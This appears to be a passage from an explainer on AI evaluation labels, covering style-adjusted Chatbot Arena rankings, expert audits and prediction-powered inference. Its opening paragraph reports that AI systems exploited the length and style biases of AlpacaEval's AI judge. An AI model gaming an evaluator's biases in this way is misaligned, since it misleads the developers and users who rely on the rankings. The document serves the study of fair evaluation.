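When nobody can run a controlled experiment, a regression can estimate how much style influences votes. An early example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Its designers at first did not control for length or style because people showed similar biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that AI systems could exploit those biases considerably once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, and it introduces a regression-based correction for length.

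Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adapted the idea to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold type. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it relative, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The regression estimates γ and the strengths together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

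Suppose model A beats model B in 65% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.62, and A's answers are always twice as long. The length term is then 1/3. If γ is 1.2, length accounts for 0.40 and leaves 0.22 for strength, which gives an adjusted win rate of about 55%. This is a fairer estimate of A's quality if voters were rewarding padding, but if A's answers were longer because they included a step that B left out, the adjustment has removed real quality.

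Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it shows its reasoning. In their results, length was the most important style factor. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to Huang and colleagues, the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025. In their own experiment, a chatbot trained by NVIDIA's staff led the best one trained by an AI agent by 1,182 points to 1,161 without the adjustment, but only by 1,095 to 1,094 with it.

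Does adjusting bring a ranking closer to actual ability? Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this in *What Wins a Vote?* with about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, the French comparison site. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. One model fell 48 places and another rose 43. The researchers then compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models that also appeared in a broad index of AI capabilities, the correlations with that index were:

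| Ranking | Correlation with the capability index |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.717 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.703 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.635 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show that adjusting for formatting did harm. But they also don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. Capability tests also leave out qualities such as clarity, which voters may rightly reward.

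The estimates also depend on the setting and on which other features are adjusted for. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold type went with 19% higher odds of winning when the researchers adjusted only for formatting, and 11% higher odds when they also adjusted for length and language. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that style had different effects in answers based on web searches than in ordinary chat, so the site went back to unadjusted scores for those answers while it studied the question. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time to the controls, in case voters favour faster models.

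Regression can reuse existing votes, but it corrects the ranking of models, not the label on any particular answer. It can adjust only for features that someone has measured. Counting words and headings, for example, would not identify which long answers about Venus are false. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that similar corrections to AI judges can turn moderate differences in quality into ties.

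### Narrower questions, sources and tools

Asking annotators a different question may prevent some shared errors. When the question is "Which answer is better?", length, tone and accuracy all influence a single choice. For the Mercury item, a developer could instead ask which planet each answer names, which planet an astronomy source gives as the closest on average, and whether the two match. An annotator could still enjoy the Venus essay, but would have to record that its conclusion was wrong. Rewording the question also removed the bias of the football fans in the second section.

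In the study by Ali and colleagues, two of the online panels used a form that asked about individual features of the eye, while the other two discussed only the overall grade. The panels with the form reached consensus in fewer rounds, and both pairs agreed about equally well with the in-person panel's grades. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes AI evaluators that similarly reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of just reading the answer.

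Narrow questions take longer to answer, and a first impression can still influence each answer, as it did for the crowdworkers who marked answers to the wrong question as factually false. A checklist also leaves out whatever the people who wrote it didn't think of. The radiologists' scale for knees was such a checklist, and they all missed the same things because they followed it carefully.

Sources and tools can change what annotators are able to notice. In the study by Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues, one of the three specialists marked four times as many haemorrhages per photograph as either of the others. The researchers later learned in interviews that this specialist had switched on the contrast enhancement more often. All three had the same software, so giving people a tool isn't enough if the instructions let them decide when to use it. The study had no independent standard, so some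 of the extra marks may not have been real haemorrhages.

Tools can also influence all annotators in the same way, as with the suggested labels in the third section. When specialists in that study corrected an AI model's lesion marks, they agreed with each other much more closely, but they also kept more than 90% of the marks. If the model had mistaken dust for a lesion, all of them would have started from the same mistake. It is safer for annotators to record their own judgement before they see a suggestion, and to cite the source they relied on.

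### What 400 expert checks can buy

The methods described so far look for particular errors. To find out how many labels are wrong overall, a developer can have experts check a random sample. If 80 of 400 randomly chosen labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, and its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%, whether the dataset contains ten thousand items or ten million.

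Suppose a developer has 10,000 items from the 80/20 dataset in the second section, with one vote each, and an expert check costs as much as 20 ordinary votes. For the price of the 400 checks, the developer could buy 8,000 votes, enough to give 4,000 of the items two more votes each. Accuracy on those items would rise from 80% to 84.8%, a net gain of about 190 correct labels, compared with 80 from the expert checks. The votes are the better purchase if the only aim is to correct as many labels as possible right away.

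But the developer would not learn from the extra votes that about 15% of the labels on those items were still wrong. If every item already had five votes, further votes would make the labels slightly worse, while 400 checks would still measure the error rate and find about 57 wrong labels, around 55 of them on misleading items. An expert who read those misleading items might notice what they have in common, such as long answers that repeat a popular misconception. If the developer could use that pattern to pick out all 2,000 misleading items, expert labels for those items alone would remove about 95% of the errors. In the third section, reviewing every item without a unanimous vote removed a smaller share of the errors and required checking 51% of the dataset.

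The sample must include items on which everyone agreed, because a strong shared error can lead all the annotators to choose the same wrong label. The experts should also label each item without seeing the existing label, since *JABER* showed that a new label can be informative where another review is not.

The audit's accuracy depends on the experts. If they are wrong on a random 5% of two-option items, they will disagree with 23% of the labels when the true error rate is 20%, which is a modest overestimate. The estimate is much worse if they share the annotators' misconceptions. Experts who made the same mistakes on half of the mislabeled items would put the error rate at about 10%, and the calculated standard error would not reflect this bias. The specialists' many mistakes in *DeepFact* suggest that this is a real danger for hard questions. Giving the experts sources, time to work and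 some planted errors to test them can reduce the danger, but adds to the cost.

### Using a small expert sample to correct a large cheap one

After an audit, the developer has a few hundred expert labels and many thousands of cheap ones. Prediction-powered inference combines them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a small set of careful measurements and a large set of predictions from a machine-learning model. For an average, the formula is

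corrected average = average of the cheap labels − average of (cheap label − expert label)

The cheap labels in the first average come from the large dataset, of size N. The second average comes from the n items that have both kinds of label, and it measures the bias of the cheap labels. For averages, survey statisticians have long known the method as the difference estimator. The 95% interval is

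corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of (cheap − expert) / n + variance of cheap / N)

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error. Crowdworkers, by majority vote, mark errors in 4% of 20,000 answers. Experts check a random sample of 400 other answers from the same chatbot and find errors in 80, or 20%. The crowdworkers had marked errors in only 16 of those 80 answers and in none of the other 320, so they marked 4% of this sample too. The corrected figure subtracts the crowdworkers' error on the sample from their original figure: 4% − (4% − 20%) = 20%.

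The experts' sample alone would also have given 20%. Adding the cheap labels makes the estimate only slightly more precise here, reducing the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.84, because the crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors. If the cheap labels came instead from an AI judge that was wrong on 5% of answers, with half of its mistakes false alarms and half missed errors, the standard error would be about 1.15 points. Experts alone would have to check about 1,200 answers to match that.

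In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the method to comparisons between translation systems and used a version with an adjustable weight, λ, on the cheap scores:

corrected average = λ × average of the cheap scores + average of (human score − λ × cheap score)

When λ is 0, only the human scores count, and when λ is 1, this is the formula above. With the best λ and plenty of cheap scores, the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between cheap and human scores. (When two systems are compared, the correlation is between the cheap and human score differences.) In the example, the crowdworkers' labels correlate with the experts' at 0.41, which saves 17% of the expert labels, and the AI judge's correlate at 0.84, which saves 71%.

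A bias that affects every item equally, such as a panel scoring every answer 2 points too high, does not reduce the savings, because the correction removes it and the correlation is unaffected. Even a judge whose scores run opposite to people's can be useful, because λ can be negative. Errors that affect some items and not others, such as overlooking mistakes only in confident answers, do reduce the savings.

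*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a related correction based on how often a judge detects real errors and how often it raises false alarms. If crowdworkers detect 20% of errors, raise no false alarms, and mark 4% of answers as wrong, the estimated error rate is 4% / 0.2, or 20%. The correction is accurate only if the detection and false alarm rates still apply to the new answers. If the chatbot's next version writes more confidently, crowdworkers may detect only 10% of its errors, and using the old detection rate would make its estimated error rate half the true rate.

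In its basic form, prediction-powered inference similarly requires the expert-checked items to represent the same mix as the rest. It also corrects averages, not individual labels. The developer in the example learns that a fifth of the answers contain errors but not which ones, so a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would still learn to overlook those errors. And the corrected average moves towards the experts' answers, so it includes in full any error the experts make.

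### When labels record only taste

If people are choosing which of two poems they like better, no expert can show that the majority is wrong. A developer can still test whether the votes record a stable preference by swapping the order of the poems or delaying one of them by a second. If either change alters the winner, the label depends partly on how the poems were presented.

Researchers can also ask people again after they have spent more time with the answers. In the French data, bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. The figures for varied vocabulary were much closer, at 16.2% and 13.7%. Perhaps formatting appeals mostly at first glance. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have had different tastes or asked different questions. To find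 out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to vote early or late.

A developer can also check whose taste the labels reflect. When researchers calculated separate rankings for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, the rankings differed greatly from the overall one, so an accurate average can still describe few of the people in it. A website's visitors may also differ from the public that a chatbot is meant to serve. A developer could survey a random sample of 400 members of the public as the reference standard and use their answers to correct the average of 100,000 website votes, with the same formula as for factual errors.
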